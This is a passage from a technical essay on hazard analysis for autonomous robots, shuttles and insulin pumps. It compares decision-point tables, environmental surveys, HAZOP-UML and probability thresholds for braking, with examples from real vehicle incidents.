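At each decision point, the analyst needs a list of the system's options. Osborne and colleagues derive it from the variables the system controls, since those are the only ones it can decide about. The delivery robot can change its speed and direction but not the position of a wall, which leads to the four options for the blind corner. An autonomous shuttle at a British roundabout can enter at different speeds, or stop and wait. For an insulin pump, the variable is the dose, and Hawkins and colleagues list four options: increase the infusion, decrease it, maintain it or stop the pump.

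The rule keeps the list short and makes omissions easier to notice. It also turns a continuous range into a few categories, so "reduced speed" covers everything from a slight slowdown to a crawl. That is good enough for finding a hazard, but engineers will later have to decide what speed is low enough.

The same reasoning limits which facts the analyst needs to consider. At the roundabout, a cyclist to the shuttle's right is relevant to whether it should enter. Osborne and colleagues treat a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind as irrelevant because that person would not influence the decision. This is right for a vehicle that can only go forward or wait, but if the shuttle could also reverse, the pedestrian might matter a great deal. An analyst who leaves out an option can therefore also miss parts of the environment that are relevant to it.

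The York example may apply the rule too narrowly. The robots control more than speed and direction. They also open and close doors through the building management system, and one safety requirement from the analysis has them give audible and visible warnings near blind corners. A robot could choose to sound a warning, or to close a door while someone is in the doorway, but neither choice follows from a list based on movement. It would be safer to start by listing everything the machine can command, including through other systems.

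### Interactions outside the mission

A more basic weakness of use cases is that they describe what the designers want the machine to do. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers at Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran into this in 2011, while studying a proposed robot waiter that would take an order, collect a drink from the bar and bring it to the customer. In six sessions between April and June, the team worked through the waiter's tasks with guidewords from SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for software. The guidewords cover services that the system omits, provides when it shouldn't, provides early or late, or provides with an obviously or subtly wrong value. A full analysis would have taken too long, so the team covered only enough combinations of task and guideword to demonstrate the method.

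The sessions produced some useful safety requirements, mostly about spilled drinks and a robot arm hitting the bar. But the team noticed that it kept turning from the guidewords to discuss the café. If the robot crossed the room too fast, the severity depended on whether it hit a chair or a child, and nothing in the guidewords prompted anyone to ask what might be in the room. The worksheets listed only the external things the job already involved, such as tables, cups and customers.

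Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore distinguish mission tasks, which the robot needs to do its job, from non-mission tasks, which it needs to stay operational and avoid causing harm in the meantime. Fetching a drink is a mission task. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, give examples of non-mission tasks for the same café, such as dealing with holes in the floor, children who have no interest in ordering, and guide dogs. Non-mission tasks may well make up most of what an autonomous robot must be able to do. A robot in a café has to deal with whatever comes in, whereas an automatic train on a closed track largely avoids such tasks.

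Both York procedures require analysts to consider non-mission interactions. Osborne and colleagues don't prescribe a way to find them, but they name the Bristol team's method, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), as one possibility. In ESHA, analysts examine the robot's surroundings before its internals. They need to know roughly what job the robot does to decide which surroundings to survey, but they don't work through its task list.

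| Class | Guidewords | Examples from a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other | Corridors, polished tiles, full-height mirrors, artificial light |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, line, surface, volume (immovable, movable or moving) | Lamps, trailing cables, spilt beads, trolleys |
| Agents | Automatic machines, other autonomous systems, animals, humans | Cleaning robots, guide dogs, children playing with the robot |

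The method sorts obstacles by geometry because a list of particular objects would never end, whereas anything with a shape must appear to the robot's sensors as a point, a line, a surface or a volume. The analysts supply the particular objects in each category. They work through the guidewords using a three-part checklist, with one part for each class. For every item they find, they fill in a worksheet row with the normal interaction, how it could fail, the consequences and possible safety measures.

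### What the Bristol trials found

Outside participants first tried ESHA at a workshop in September 2011, where a group of four applied it to the robot waiter in under two hours. They identified many safety requirements, and one row of their worksheet concerned the robot slipping on water or broken glass. They needed help from the method's developers to finish, left a column empty because they found it hard to fill in, and asked for clearer instructions on the order of work.

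A tutorial at the same workshop applied the method to a search-and-rescue robot. The participants, who had no previous training in hazard analysis, considered burning rooms and the edge of a vertical drop. They said the method made them think of issues they might otherwise have missed. None of the researchers or supervisors on the rescue project knew enough about rescue work to be confident in the list of hazards.

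The most extensive trial was in a 2012 master's dissertation on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student listed dozens of items, including those in the table above, and analysed some of them in detail. For a staircase, the student considered that the robot might not notice the stairs or might mistake them for a wall, and proposed remedies ranging from a baby gate to a sensor pointed at the floor. But the student drew up the list by brainstorming, without surveying a real care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues accept that a domain expert might challenge some entries.

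These results suggest that people can use ESHA, but they provide very little evidence of how much those people would miss. The trials were all partial, and none compared the resulting list with an independent record of what robots encounter in such places. Dogramadzi and colleagues described their approach as broad but shallow and planned a complete analysis of one application to test their claim that it was comprehensive. Harper and Caleb-Solly later reported generally positive comments from further workshops, though most participants were robotics researchers and students, not safety practitioners.

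The number of non-mission interactions also grows quickly as a robot takes on more tasks in more places, and Dogramadzi and colleagues expect that listing them by hand will become too much work for engineers of sophisticated robots. They suggest that such robots will eventually have to identify new features of their surroundings and develop suitable safety functions while in service. The robot would then do part of the hazard identification itself, and engineers would have to find a way to assure that part too.

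### What a missing element removes

Everything in the diagram depends on the domain model. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that if the model lacks a key element of the environment, the analyst may miss critical interactions. If the model of the York building contained no glass doors, for example, the analyst would have no reason to ask whether one was ahead, so there would be no decision point for it, no options and no hazardous scenario. The diagram would still look complete, and the later steps would not correct the omission even if the analyst applied them perfectly.

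General entries offer some protection against omissions. A robot whose model includes "moving object in the path" will at least have a decision point for a guide dog, even if nobody thought of dogs. The entry leaves out details such as the person holding the harness, but stopping for an unspecified object may be safe enough. The protection fails when no general entry covers what was left out. A wet patch isn't an object in the usual sense, and the robot may never detect a glass door. So a good model probably needs both a few very broad entries and specific ones for anything that could defeat the sensors or change how the machine moves.

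### Systems with no separate decision

The diagram also assumes that understanding and deciding are separate steps. A single neural network trained end to end does both, turning sensor readings directly into commands such as steering and speed, so there may be no identifiable point at which deciding begins.

This is less of a problem for finding the decision points than one might expect, because they come from the task. Whatever software it runs, a delivery robot approaching a blind corner will carry on, slow down, turn away or stop, and an analyst can draw those options without knowing how the software works. The analyst must still choose which moments to examine, because a network that updates its commands many times a second is in a sense always deciding.

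Understanding points are harder. Asking "Is a blind corner on the route?" is useful only if something in the system corresponds to an answer. An end-to-end network may have no variable for engineers to read. They can then see that the robot failed to slow down but, as with Waymo's cars and the school buses, can't easily tell whether the perception or the choice was at fault. The York trial doesn't show how well the method works for such networks. Its robots seem to have had a separate path planner, because Osborne and colleagues attribute some of the possible outcomes to bugs in path planning.

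### Testing the domain model for completeness

Osborne and colleagues leave the completeness of the domain model to further work, pointing to early research that uses modelling and simulation. Hawkins and colleagues include an explicit claim in the safety case that the model has information about every element that could affect safe operation, and a validation report has to support this claim. They require engineers to check the model's scope and level of detail, but they describe concrete checks only for the operating scenarios. Experienced people with different backgrounds should review the scenarios, using simulations to picture what each one involves, and engineers should compare the scenarios with data from systems already in operation.

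The comparison with field data would also work for the domain model. Anything in the logs that no entry in the model covers is a gap. At Uber, this check should have exposed the software's failure to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. However, somebody has to run the machine, or one like it, first, and rare things may not appear in the logs until they hurt someone.

Harper and Caleb-Solly look for a more principled test. They concede that the original ESHA guidewords are informal and that nobody has proved them complete. Their proposal is to rebuild the guidewords on an ontology, a formal scheme of the kinds of things that exist and the relations between them. If E is everything the machine could encounter and T₁ to Tₙ are the types in the scheme, they want

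T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ = E, with Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

The condition is that everything belongs to exactly one type. They started from an existing scheme, the Unified Foundational Ontology, but found that it didn't fully meet this condition. It divides individual things into those that persist, such as a door, and those that unfold over time, such as a delivery, and they argue that two more types are needed to close the gaps. They would also add boundaries that exist only by convention, such as the line between two rooms at an open doorway, because people and machines may change their behaviour there.

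Even if this succeeds, it will establish completeness only for very abstract types. Harper and Caleb-Solly expect gaps to reappear once analysts apply the scheme to a real domain. One can list junctions, bends and straight sections, for example, but not every road that could be built from them. They hope the scheme would at least let analysts know where their list was incomplete. In 2021 this was still a research plan with a fragment of the scheme worked out, so it is too early to rely on it.

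The team was also trying a measure called situation coverage on a driverless road vehicle. They planned to use ESHA to review the vehicle's route, write simulator test scenarios from the results, and measure how much of the operational design domain the tests covered. Coverage is calculated as a fraction of what the model contains, so if the model leaves out guide dogs, a test programme can reach 100 per cent without including one. The measure is good at finding neglected combinations of known elements, but finding unknown elements still depends on surveys, reviewers and field data.

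The same dependence could spread to the machine itself. Harper and Caleb-Solly suggest using ESHA to specify what the training data for a learned system should contain, since a system trained on data that systematically omits something is likely to have a matching gap in its behaviour. This is sensible, but if engineers base both the training data and the safety analysis on a single list, anything missing from the list will be missing from both, and the analysis will be weakest in the situations the machine handles worst. Having a separate team survey the environment for the safety analysis would reduce that risk.

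## Comparing each option with the real and the believed state of the world

After drawing the decision points and options, analysts combine each option with the real state of the environment and with the system's belief state. They do this in Steps 3 and 4 of DSA, and in Activities 6 and 7 of SACE. They judge the outcome of every combination and write up the dangerous ones in a standard form. "Belief" here means only a value in the software, such as a flag that records an obstacle ahead.

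Both procedures usually treat the real and believed states as true or false. For a single feature, such as an object in the path, that gives four possibilities. If the object is there, the system may have detected it or missed it. If there is no object, the system may have correctly detected nothing or detected an object that doesn't exist.

### The delivery robot at a blind corner

Osborne and colleagues published part of this analysis for the York delivery robot as it approaches a blind corner with a static object in its path. Their table has one row per combination. The grid below shows the same verdicts with one row per option.

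| Option | Present and detected | Present but missed | Absent but detected | Absent, none detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on at current speed | Hazardous: collision | Hazardous | Safe, but only through a path-planning bug | Correct |
| Carry on at reduced speed | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but only through a path-planning bug | Safe, but only through a path-planning bug |
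| Take another route | Correct | Safe, but based on a wrong understanding | Safe, but only through a path-planning bug | Not printed |
| Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Potentially unsafe: sudden stop | Not printed |

The published table has 14 of the 16 possible rows. It omits the two in which the robot correctly detects nothing but takes another route or stops anyway.

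In the top left case, the robot has detected the corner and the object but continues at full speed and hits the object. Its world model is correct, so the problem is in how it chooses an action. For example, the planner might put too much weight on arriving on time. McDermid and colleagues would find this case in their search for decisions that are undesirable even with a perfect world model.

One column to the right, the robot makes the same choice and has the same collision, but this time it has not detected the object. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, a 2022 York paper, points out that the part of a system that makes decisions has to treat the world model as true, because it has nothing to check the model against. Engineers would therefore have to improve the sensing, or make the robot more cautious wherever its view is blocked, since correcting the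 planner's priorities would not help.

A false detection causes trouble in the opposite direction. The path is clear, but the robot detects an obstacle and stops. Osborne and colleagues judge this potentially unsafe because the stop may be sudden, and a person walking close behind could fall over the robot. (They call this case a false negative, but the usual term is false positive.)

The outcome can also be safe by luck. If the robot fails to detect the object but takes another route for an unrelated reason, nobody gets hurt. A team that recorded only collisions would overlook the failed detection, which could cause a collision on the next trip. Likewise, a robot that detects a non-existent object and drives straight at it is safe only because its two errors cancel out.

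The "path-planning bug" verdict fits that last case well, but it seems wrong for a robot that detours around an object it has falsely detected. A planner that avoids a reported obstacle is working correctly, and the error is in the detection. Engineers who accepted the verdict would look for the fault in the wrong software.

The same categories are useful for counting errors in tests. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) is a benchmark for robots whose plans come from large multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Its error analysis separates missed hazards (the second column of the grid) from false alarms (the third column), and a further analysis covers robots that recognise a hazard but still act unsafely (the first column).

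### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Analysts can easily overlook the hazards of stopping because it looks safe. Osborne and colleagues give an example with their passenger shuttle at the British roundabout. The obvious danger is that the shuttle enters while a cyclist is on the roundabout to its right. But if there is no cyclist and the shuttle brakes sharply anyway, the driver behind may run into it. Hawkins and colleagues describe the same case, with the shuttle stopping because of a false belief, and consider a rear-end collision less severe than hitting the cyclist.

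Collisions like this have happened on public roads. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating sudden braking by Zoox's self-driving cars after two rear-end collisions injured motorcyclists, and Zoox later agreed to recall 258 vehicles (Claims Journal, 2025). According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025), the cars might brake hard unexpectedly when, for example, a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approaches rapidly from behind.

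The second example is about the worst moment to brake, so the analyst should treat traffic behind the vehicle as a relevant feature whenever "stop" is an option. The notice doesn't mention false detections, so the software could have detected a cyclist correctly and then braked too hard.

Other needless slowdowns have proved less serious. NHTSA also investigated complaints that Teslas using driver-assistance features had suddenly lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speeds with no vehicle in front. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that the agency closed the investigation partly because it considered the hazard to drivers and occupants low. Sudden braking incidents had also fallen from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025. The danger of an unneeded stop depends on how hard the machine brakes and who is behind it, but the robot's grid includes neither factor.

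### When leaving things alone is the dangerous choice

For the insulin pump, the feature is whether the patient's blood sugar has risen. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, the pump correctly detects a rise but maintains the current insulin rate, so the patient's blood sugar could climb to an unsafe level. As in the first robot case, the system makes the wrong choice even though its belief is correct.

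If the pump fails to detect the rise and maintains the rate, the patient is in the same danger as before. If it detects a rise that never happened and increases the infusion, it could lower the patient's blood sugar too much. Stopping is usually a safe option for a delivery robot, but each of the pump's four options would be wrong for some patient at some moment.

### Writing down the hazardous scenarios

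Analysts rewrite each dangerous combination as a hazardous scenario, which consists of the operating scenario, the relevant state of the environment and the decision. Both York procedures use this form.

| Operating scenario | Environment state | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Robot travels to its destination | Blind corner ahead, static object in the path | Continue at current speed |
| Shuttle approaches a roundabout | Cyclist to the right | Enter |
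| Shuttle approaches a roundabout | No cyclist | Stop and wait |
| Pump monitors blood sugar | Blood sugar rises | Maintain the infusion rate |

Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief state out of the hazardous scenarios because they regard a belief as only a hypothesised cause of the failure. If the robot hits the object, the harm is the same whether the robot missed it or detected it and chose badly, so both cases belong under one scenario. In the robot's grid, five of the 14 printed cases are hazardous or potentially unsafe, but they reduce to three scenarios: the object is there and the robot carries on at full speed, the object is there and it carries on more slowly, or nothing is there and it stops.

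This is a sensible choice because the scenario remains valid if engineers replace the sensors, and it works for an end-to-end network in which nobody can identify a belief. But engineers who later look for causes will need to know which beliefs could lead to each scenario. SACE requires separate documentation of the full analysis, so they will have this information as long as the two documents are kept together.

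### How severity enters

Hawkins and colleagues let analysts assign a severity to each outcome, from minor injuries to deaths, and consider what would make the outcome worse. If the robot fails to detect someone standing in its path, an adult might get a bruise or a cut, but a small child might suffer broken bones. If the robot detects the person and slows down on a wet floor, its wheels may slip and it may hit the person faster than the analyst expected.

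At the roundabout, it matters even more who gets hit. The occupants of another car may have minor injuries or none, whereas a cyclist may die. An icy road could make the collision worse for the car's occupants too, by letting the impact push their car into a fixed object. With the insulin pump, a needless reduction in insulin during a spike in blood sugar could be fatal if the patient has other health complications or if no clinician notices.

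Speed affects severity directly, and a January 2026 crash is a real example of the verdict "hazardous, perhaps less severe". A Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo's account in CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026), the car detected someone and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. NHTSA said the child had minor injuries. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so at 6 mph the car had (6/17)² ≈ 0.12, or about an eighth, of its original energy.

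It also shows how much the analysis depends on the choice of decision point. If the analysis starts when the child appears, the car can do little except brake. But the car had already chosen a speed at which to pass the SUV, which was blocking its view. That choice is a separate decision, with its own row in the table, where the question is whether a lower speed would have been reasonable.

Other hazard analyses rate more than severity. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) covers automated vehicles in a depot. It separates speeds below 10 mph from speeds of 10 to 25 mph, and depots that restrict pedestrians from those that don't. An impact at 25 mph could be life-threatening. The analysis then follows ISO 26262 and rates each hazard for severity, exposure (roughly, how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved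 could still avoid the harm). The York tables have no columns for exposure or controllability, so they don't distinguish a situation that arises every day from one that arises once in ten years.

### How fast the table grows

Each yes-or-no feature has two real states and two belief states, which makes four combinations. With *n* features there are 4ⁿ, and with *k* options the full table has

k × 4ⁿ rows.

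With four options, the table has 16 rows for one feature, 64 for two, 4,096 for five and more than four million for ten.

Osborne and colleagues keep their table to 16 rows by treating the blind corner and the static object as one feature, so both are present or neither is, and the robot has detected both or neither. This makes the table readable, but it leaves out a robot that has detected the corner and missed the object behind it. That is probably the most common case, because a corner is blind when the robot can't see what is behind it. Slowing down is sensible in that case, but it is a mistake if the robot knows about the object and still drives at it. An analyst would need the 64-row table to distinguish the two.

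Analysts can shorten the table by omitting the belief column for any feature that affects only the severity. Such a feature doubles the number of rows instead of quadrupling it. Suppose an analyst adds "adult or child" and "wet or dry floor" to a 16-row table for a person in the path. The table grows to 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 rows if the robot ignores both features when it chooses, but to 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 if its choice depends on what it believes about them. Analysts can also strike out impossible combinations, as Hawkins and colleagues do with one row of their table.

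Osborne and colleagues criticise HAZOP-UML because it quickly produces more combinations than a team can usefully analyse. Their own method has the same problem if a decision depends on many features. It stays manageable only when the analyst can narrow each decision point to the one or two features that matter, which is easier in a university corridor than at a busy junction.

### From yes or no to a probability

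"False" in the belief column can mean that the machine looked and found nothing, or that it couldn't see. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) shows the difference with a simulated driver approaching a spot where a pedestrian might be hidden. The true chance of a pedestrian was 20 per cent. When the researchers set the driver's own estimate to zero, it drove past at its preferred speed. In another simulation, they set the estimate to 20 per cent and let the driver move sideways, which allowed it to see the hidden area sooner. The robot's list of options doesn't include moving to get a better view.

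If belief is a probability, the analyst needs to know how likely a person must be before the machine should brake. The York procedures have no rule for this, but expected harm gives one. Let *p* be the probability that a person is in the path, *M* the harm of missing that person and *F* the harm of a needless stop. The machine can only brake or carry on, and to begin with, assume that braking for a real person prevents all harm and that carrying on along a clear path causes none. Then

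expected harm of braking = (1 − p)F

expected harm of carrying on = pM.

Braking has the lower expected harm when (1 − p)F < pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the machine should brake when

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose, for illustration, that F = 2 and M = 100. The threshold is 2/102, or about 0.02, so the machine should brake if there is a 2 per cent chance of a person. If it brakes whenever *p* is 0.03, about 97 of every 100 such stops will be needless, even though braking is the better choice (an expected harm of 1.94, against 3 for carrying on). Designers who want to protect pedestrians therefore have to accept many false alarms or improve the sensors. Uber's one-second wait in Tempe was a response to the same problem.

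Doctors face the same choice when they have to treat or not treat without a certain diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the threshold to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in rural Burkina Faso. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their formula as

Pₜ = 1 / (1 + B/H),

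where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* the net harm of treating one who doesn't. With B = M and H = F, this is the braking threshold again. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example from each end of the scale. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

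### What the threshold takes for granted

The medical version still applies when the first assumptions fail, because *B* and *H* are differences between outcomes. If the car detects the person late and braking prevents only half the harm, *B* falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 2/52, or about 4 per cent. If a motorcyclist is following closely and the harm of a needless stop is 20 instead of 2, the threshold is 20/120, or about 17 per cent. This second calculation keeps *B* at 100, although braking for a real person would also put the motorcyclist at risk. A fixed threshold would therefore be wrong much of the time.

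The probabilities also have to be accurate. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* states this assumption for medical predictions: of 100 people with a predicted risk of x per cent, close to x should have the disease. Suppose a car's software reports a 1 per cent chance of a person when the true chance is 5 per cent. The car will carry on, with an expected harm of 5, although braking would have reduced it to 1.9. But when the threshold is low, even large errors at higher probabilities may not change the decision. Burton and colleagues imagine a classifier whose probability for a pedestrian drops from 83 to 26 per cent between two similar frames, and both values are above 2 per cent.

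Setting *F* and *M* is partly a moral judgement. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to their formula to represent how a patient values the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. In medicine, the same patient usually bears both harms. On the road, the person ahead benefits from the stop and the rider behind is harmed by it, and neither chose the weight. The formula doesn't determine how much a developer should count each person's injury, but using it requires the developer to write down a number that others can criticise.

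The classic formula also requires the harms to be independent of the probability, which is doubtful for a car. The software may assign a low probability to a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van, because it has had so little time to detect them, and for the same reason braking may come too late to help much.

Finally, the model applies when no further information is available and there are only two options. A car gets new sensor data many times a second, so it may do better to wait for another measurement if it can still stop afterwards. It can also slow down gently. Suppose gentle slowing has a harm of 0.2 when needless and leaves a harm of 10 if someone is there. Its expected harm is then 0.2(1 − p) + 10p. With the earlier numbers, it is the best of the three options when *p* is between about 0.2 and 15 per cent. The 2 per cent threshold for hard braking results from considering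 only two options.

*Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) describes a planner that takes a similar approach to objects that may not exist. If the car doesn't have to react yet, the planner weights the costs of two manoeuvres by the probability that the object is real and finds a motion in between, which avoids harsh braking. If the car has to react immediately, the planner's safety conditions apply whatever the probability.

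### Distance and timing

A probability still leaves out where an object is and how soon the car will reach it. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup braking system that has its own lidar and outputs only "brake" or "don't brake". The system predicts the strip of ground that the car's body will sweep along its planned path, far enough ahead to cover reaction and braking. It then scores separately how much of the strip an object occupies and how urgent braking has become given the object's motion. Either score can trigger braking if it is conclusive, and otherwise the system combines them. It normally waits for several scans in a row to agree, so that one noisy measurement doesn't stop the car, but it can brake at once for an object that is already close and blocks enough of the strip.

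An analyst who records only that an object was detected leaves out details such as timing, which can decide whether anyone gets hurt. Pan and colleagues simulated a car turning at various speeds and radii, with a static obstacle at the outer edge of its path, and compared three shapes for the monitored area. With the shape that followed the curve of the car's body, the car detected the obstacle and stopped in time in every trial. With a parallelogram, it detected the obstacle too late to avoid a crash, yet a yes-or-no table would count this as a successful detection. With the third shape, it often failed to detect the obstacle at all.

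Adding a value for late detection would help. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) distinguishes between hazards that a car detects on time, detects late or misses. This would add one row per option to the robot's table, for a total of 20 instead of 16. The insulin pump also needs more values for the real state, because blood sugar can rise, fall or stay steady. Three real states, three beliefs and four options make 36 rows, which still don't distinguish a slight rise from a dangerous one.

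### Sequences and several machines

Each row describes one decision, but harm can come from a series of them. If the pump maintains the infusion rate for a few minutes after a small rise in blood sugar, it may do no harm, but if it makes the same choice all night, the patient may become seriously ill. Repeated increases can also cause harm, because insulin takes time to work. A pump that keeps raising the rate before earlier increases have taken effect could give too much insulin in total, even though each increase looked reasonable at the time.

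An analyst could cover two consecutive decisions by pairing every row of the first table with every row of the second. For the delivery robot, that gives 16 × 16 = 256 combinations, and a third decision would bring the total to 4,096. Osborne and colleagues listed extending the method to consecutive and simultaneous decisions as further work.

They had also applied it to only one robot system, in a building they could largely control. Another planned extension was to analyse several robots together. SACE covers a machine's interactions with other machines, but Hawkins and colleagues exclude the additional safety problems of machines that collaborate.

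The number of combinations grows quickly here too. Two robots with four options each have 16 pairs of choices. If one two-valued feature matters and each robot has its own belief about it, the joint table has 16 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 rows. Some dangers appear only in the joint table. For example, if two robots meet at a narrow corner and both stop and wait, they block the corridor, perhaps indefinitely, even though each robot's own table lists that choice as safe but inefficient.

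### Who judges the outcome

The procedures generate the combinations mechanically, but people judge the outcomes. The two York tables show how much their judgments can vary. The SACE table concerns a robot with an object in its path and uses nearly the same four options as the blind-corner table. If the object is there and the robot stops and waits, Osborne and colleagues call the outcome safe but inefficient, while Hawkins and colleagues call it a possible obstruction hazard.

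They also differ on a robot that fails to detect the object but takes another route. Osborne and colleagues judge this safe but based on a wrong understanding, while Hawkins and colleagues mark it "not possible". The difference is probably in the wording. The SACE option has the robot change its path in order to avoid the object, which it can't do if it hasn't detected the object. It could still change its path for another reason and avoid a collision by chance.

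The two scenarios aren't identical, which may explain some of the disagreement. But Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid wrote the first analysis and co-wrote the second, so one would expect the verdicts to agree more than those of two unconnected teams. Neither work reports a test in which separate analysts judged the same rows, and without one we can't tell how reliable the verdicts are.

Wrongly marking a row as safe matters more than wrongly marking it as hazardous, which only wastes some of the engineers' time. Osborne and colleagues exclude safe outcomes from the detailed analysis that follows, so a hazard marked as safe would not be examined again. For example, an analyst might mark a robot that stops and waits in a corridor as safe but inefficient, which would be true on most days. During a fire, however, the robot could be blocking the way out.

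## From hazardous decisions to causes and safety requirements

Engineers have to trace a hazardous scenario back to its causes before they can write useful safety requirements. If the scenario is a delivery robot continuing at full speed towards an object at a blind corner, for example, they need to work out why the robot would make that choice. In DSA, this tracing is part of Step 5, for which Osborne and colleagues use a narrowed form of HAZOP-UML, the adaptation of HAZOP for robots.

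### Applying guidewords to a robot's diagrams

In a chemical plant, a HAZOP team applies guidewords to quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. A robot has no obvious equivalents, so the analyst must first decide what to apply them to. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies them to elements of three kinds of UML diagram. In use cases, these elements are the conditions that must hold before, during and after a task. In sequence diagrams, they are the messages, which can be physical, such as a patient gripping a handle. State machines show the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them.

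Guiochet gives each kind of element its own guidewords and defines them. Six apply to a condition in a use case: "no", "other than", "as well as", "part of", "early" and "late". "No" means the robot never checks the condition, and "other than" means it judges a false condition true or a true one false. For a message, the analyst considers its order, timing, sender, receiver, contents and any condition attached to it. For example, the message might never arrive or might contain too large a value. In a state machine, the robot might switch to the wrong mode or switch too late.

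The analyst takes each element in turn and applies every guideword on its list. If a combination makes sense, the analyst fills in a table row with the deviation, its effect on the task and in the real world, its severity, possible causes and a recommendation.

Guiochet's running example is MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps elderly patients stand up, walk and sit down. One condition for the standing-up task is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guideword "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place. The patient may have to strain and could fall, so the table lists the hazard as a fall due to imbalance caused by the robot. The task has nine conditions, and applying six guidewords to each gives 54 possible deviations, not counting those for messages.

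Another condition is that the battery has enough charge to help the patient stand up and later sit down again. The analysis led to a recommendation to calculate the worst-case power consumption beforehand and display the remaining battery time. The York delivery robots have a similar battery precondition. HAZOP-UML makes questioning such preconditions routine, whereas an analyst using DSA has to remember to do it.

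### What HAZOP-UML found on three robots

Guiochet reports results for the walker and for two mobile robots with arms, from the European projects PHRIENDS and SAPHARI, that share factory floors with workers. The table adds together the results for use cases and messages.

| | MIRAS walker | PHRIENDS factory robot | SAPHARI factory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in use cases | 45 | 39 | 54 |
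| Messages | 52 | 91 | 122 |
| Deviations considered | 993 | 1,694 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 297 | 768 | 152 |
| Deviations leading to a recommendation | 157 | 394 | 86 |
| Distinct hazards | 16 | 21 | 28 |

One analyst did most of the work on each robot in less than half a month, and experts in robotics and the application then checked the results. Guiochet concludes that the number of combinations remained manageable.

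The share of deviations that the analyst could interpret ranged from 45 per cent for the PHRIENDS robot to 6 per cent for the SAPHARI robot. Guiochet describes the three projects as nearly equal in complexity, but each had a different analyst, so much of the variation may come from personal judgement. The SAPHARI analyst still identified the most hazards. The length of a HAZOP table is therefore a poor guide to how many distinct hazards it contains.

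For the walker, Guiochet also compared the method with a preliminary hazard analysis, a workshop in which a safety analyst and robotics experts list the hazards they can think of. HAZOP-UML found every hazard from the workshop and some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The complete overlap is encouraging, but less so if the analyst already knew the workshop's list. Analysing the state machine involved another 215 deviations and mostly turned up hazards the analyst had already found, but it also produced different recommendations.

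Guiochet acknowledges that HAZOP-UML's diagrams and tables do not explicitly include environmental conditions, which matter for decisions. A task therefore gets the same lines in the table whether it is done in bright light or near darkness. DSA's table starts from the state of the environment, so the two methods complement each other.

### Narrowing the search to the steps that matter

Osborne and colleagues combine them in what they call a targeted HAZOP. They start from the hazardous scenarios and mark the steps in the activity diagram that could contribute to each one. Most of these steps are understanding points. They apply guidewords only to the marked steps. Steps that lead only to safe outcomes, even inefficient ones, get no further analysis.

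The robot's decision to continue at full speed towards the blind corner depends partly on the question "Is there a blind corner on the route?" For example, "no" could mean that the software never checks because someone has switched off the map service. "Other than" could mean that it finds no corner when there is one, perhaps because the map is out of date. "Late" could mean that it finds the corner only after the robot has reached it, because the processor is overloaded. "Part of" could mean that it identifies the corners formed by walls but not the one formed by a bag beside a desk.

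These deviations all lead to the same hazardous scenario but need different remedies. A faster processor can help when the answer comes too late, but a bag missing from the map requires a more accurate map. The analyst also has to examine the decision itself, since the robot may have information about the corner and still not slow down.

Hawkins's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes separate guidewords for perception, planning and action, taken from research on an unmanned protective vehicle. The planning words include "conflicting" and "physically not possible". An analyst could use them to ask whether the robot might try to speed up and slow down at once, or plan a stop that its brakes can't achieve. Hawkins advises analysts to treat such lists as guidance and add words where necessary.

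### The York comparison

DSA and the targeted HAZOP produced 32 safety requirements for the whole delivery system, three on the building management system and 29 on the robots. To test whether the targeting had missed anything, Osborne and colleagues also carried out a full HAZOP-UML, applying guidewords to every logical step in the activity diagrams. It ran to 834 lines and took a great deal of time but led to no further requirements on the robots.

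This is good evidence that, for this system, the analysts could skip the steps that lead only to safe outcomes without losing requirements. It is much weaker evidence that the 32 requirements are complete, because both analyses used the same diagrams and would have missed anything the diagrams left out.

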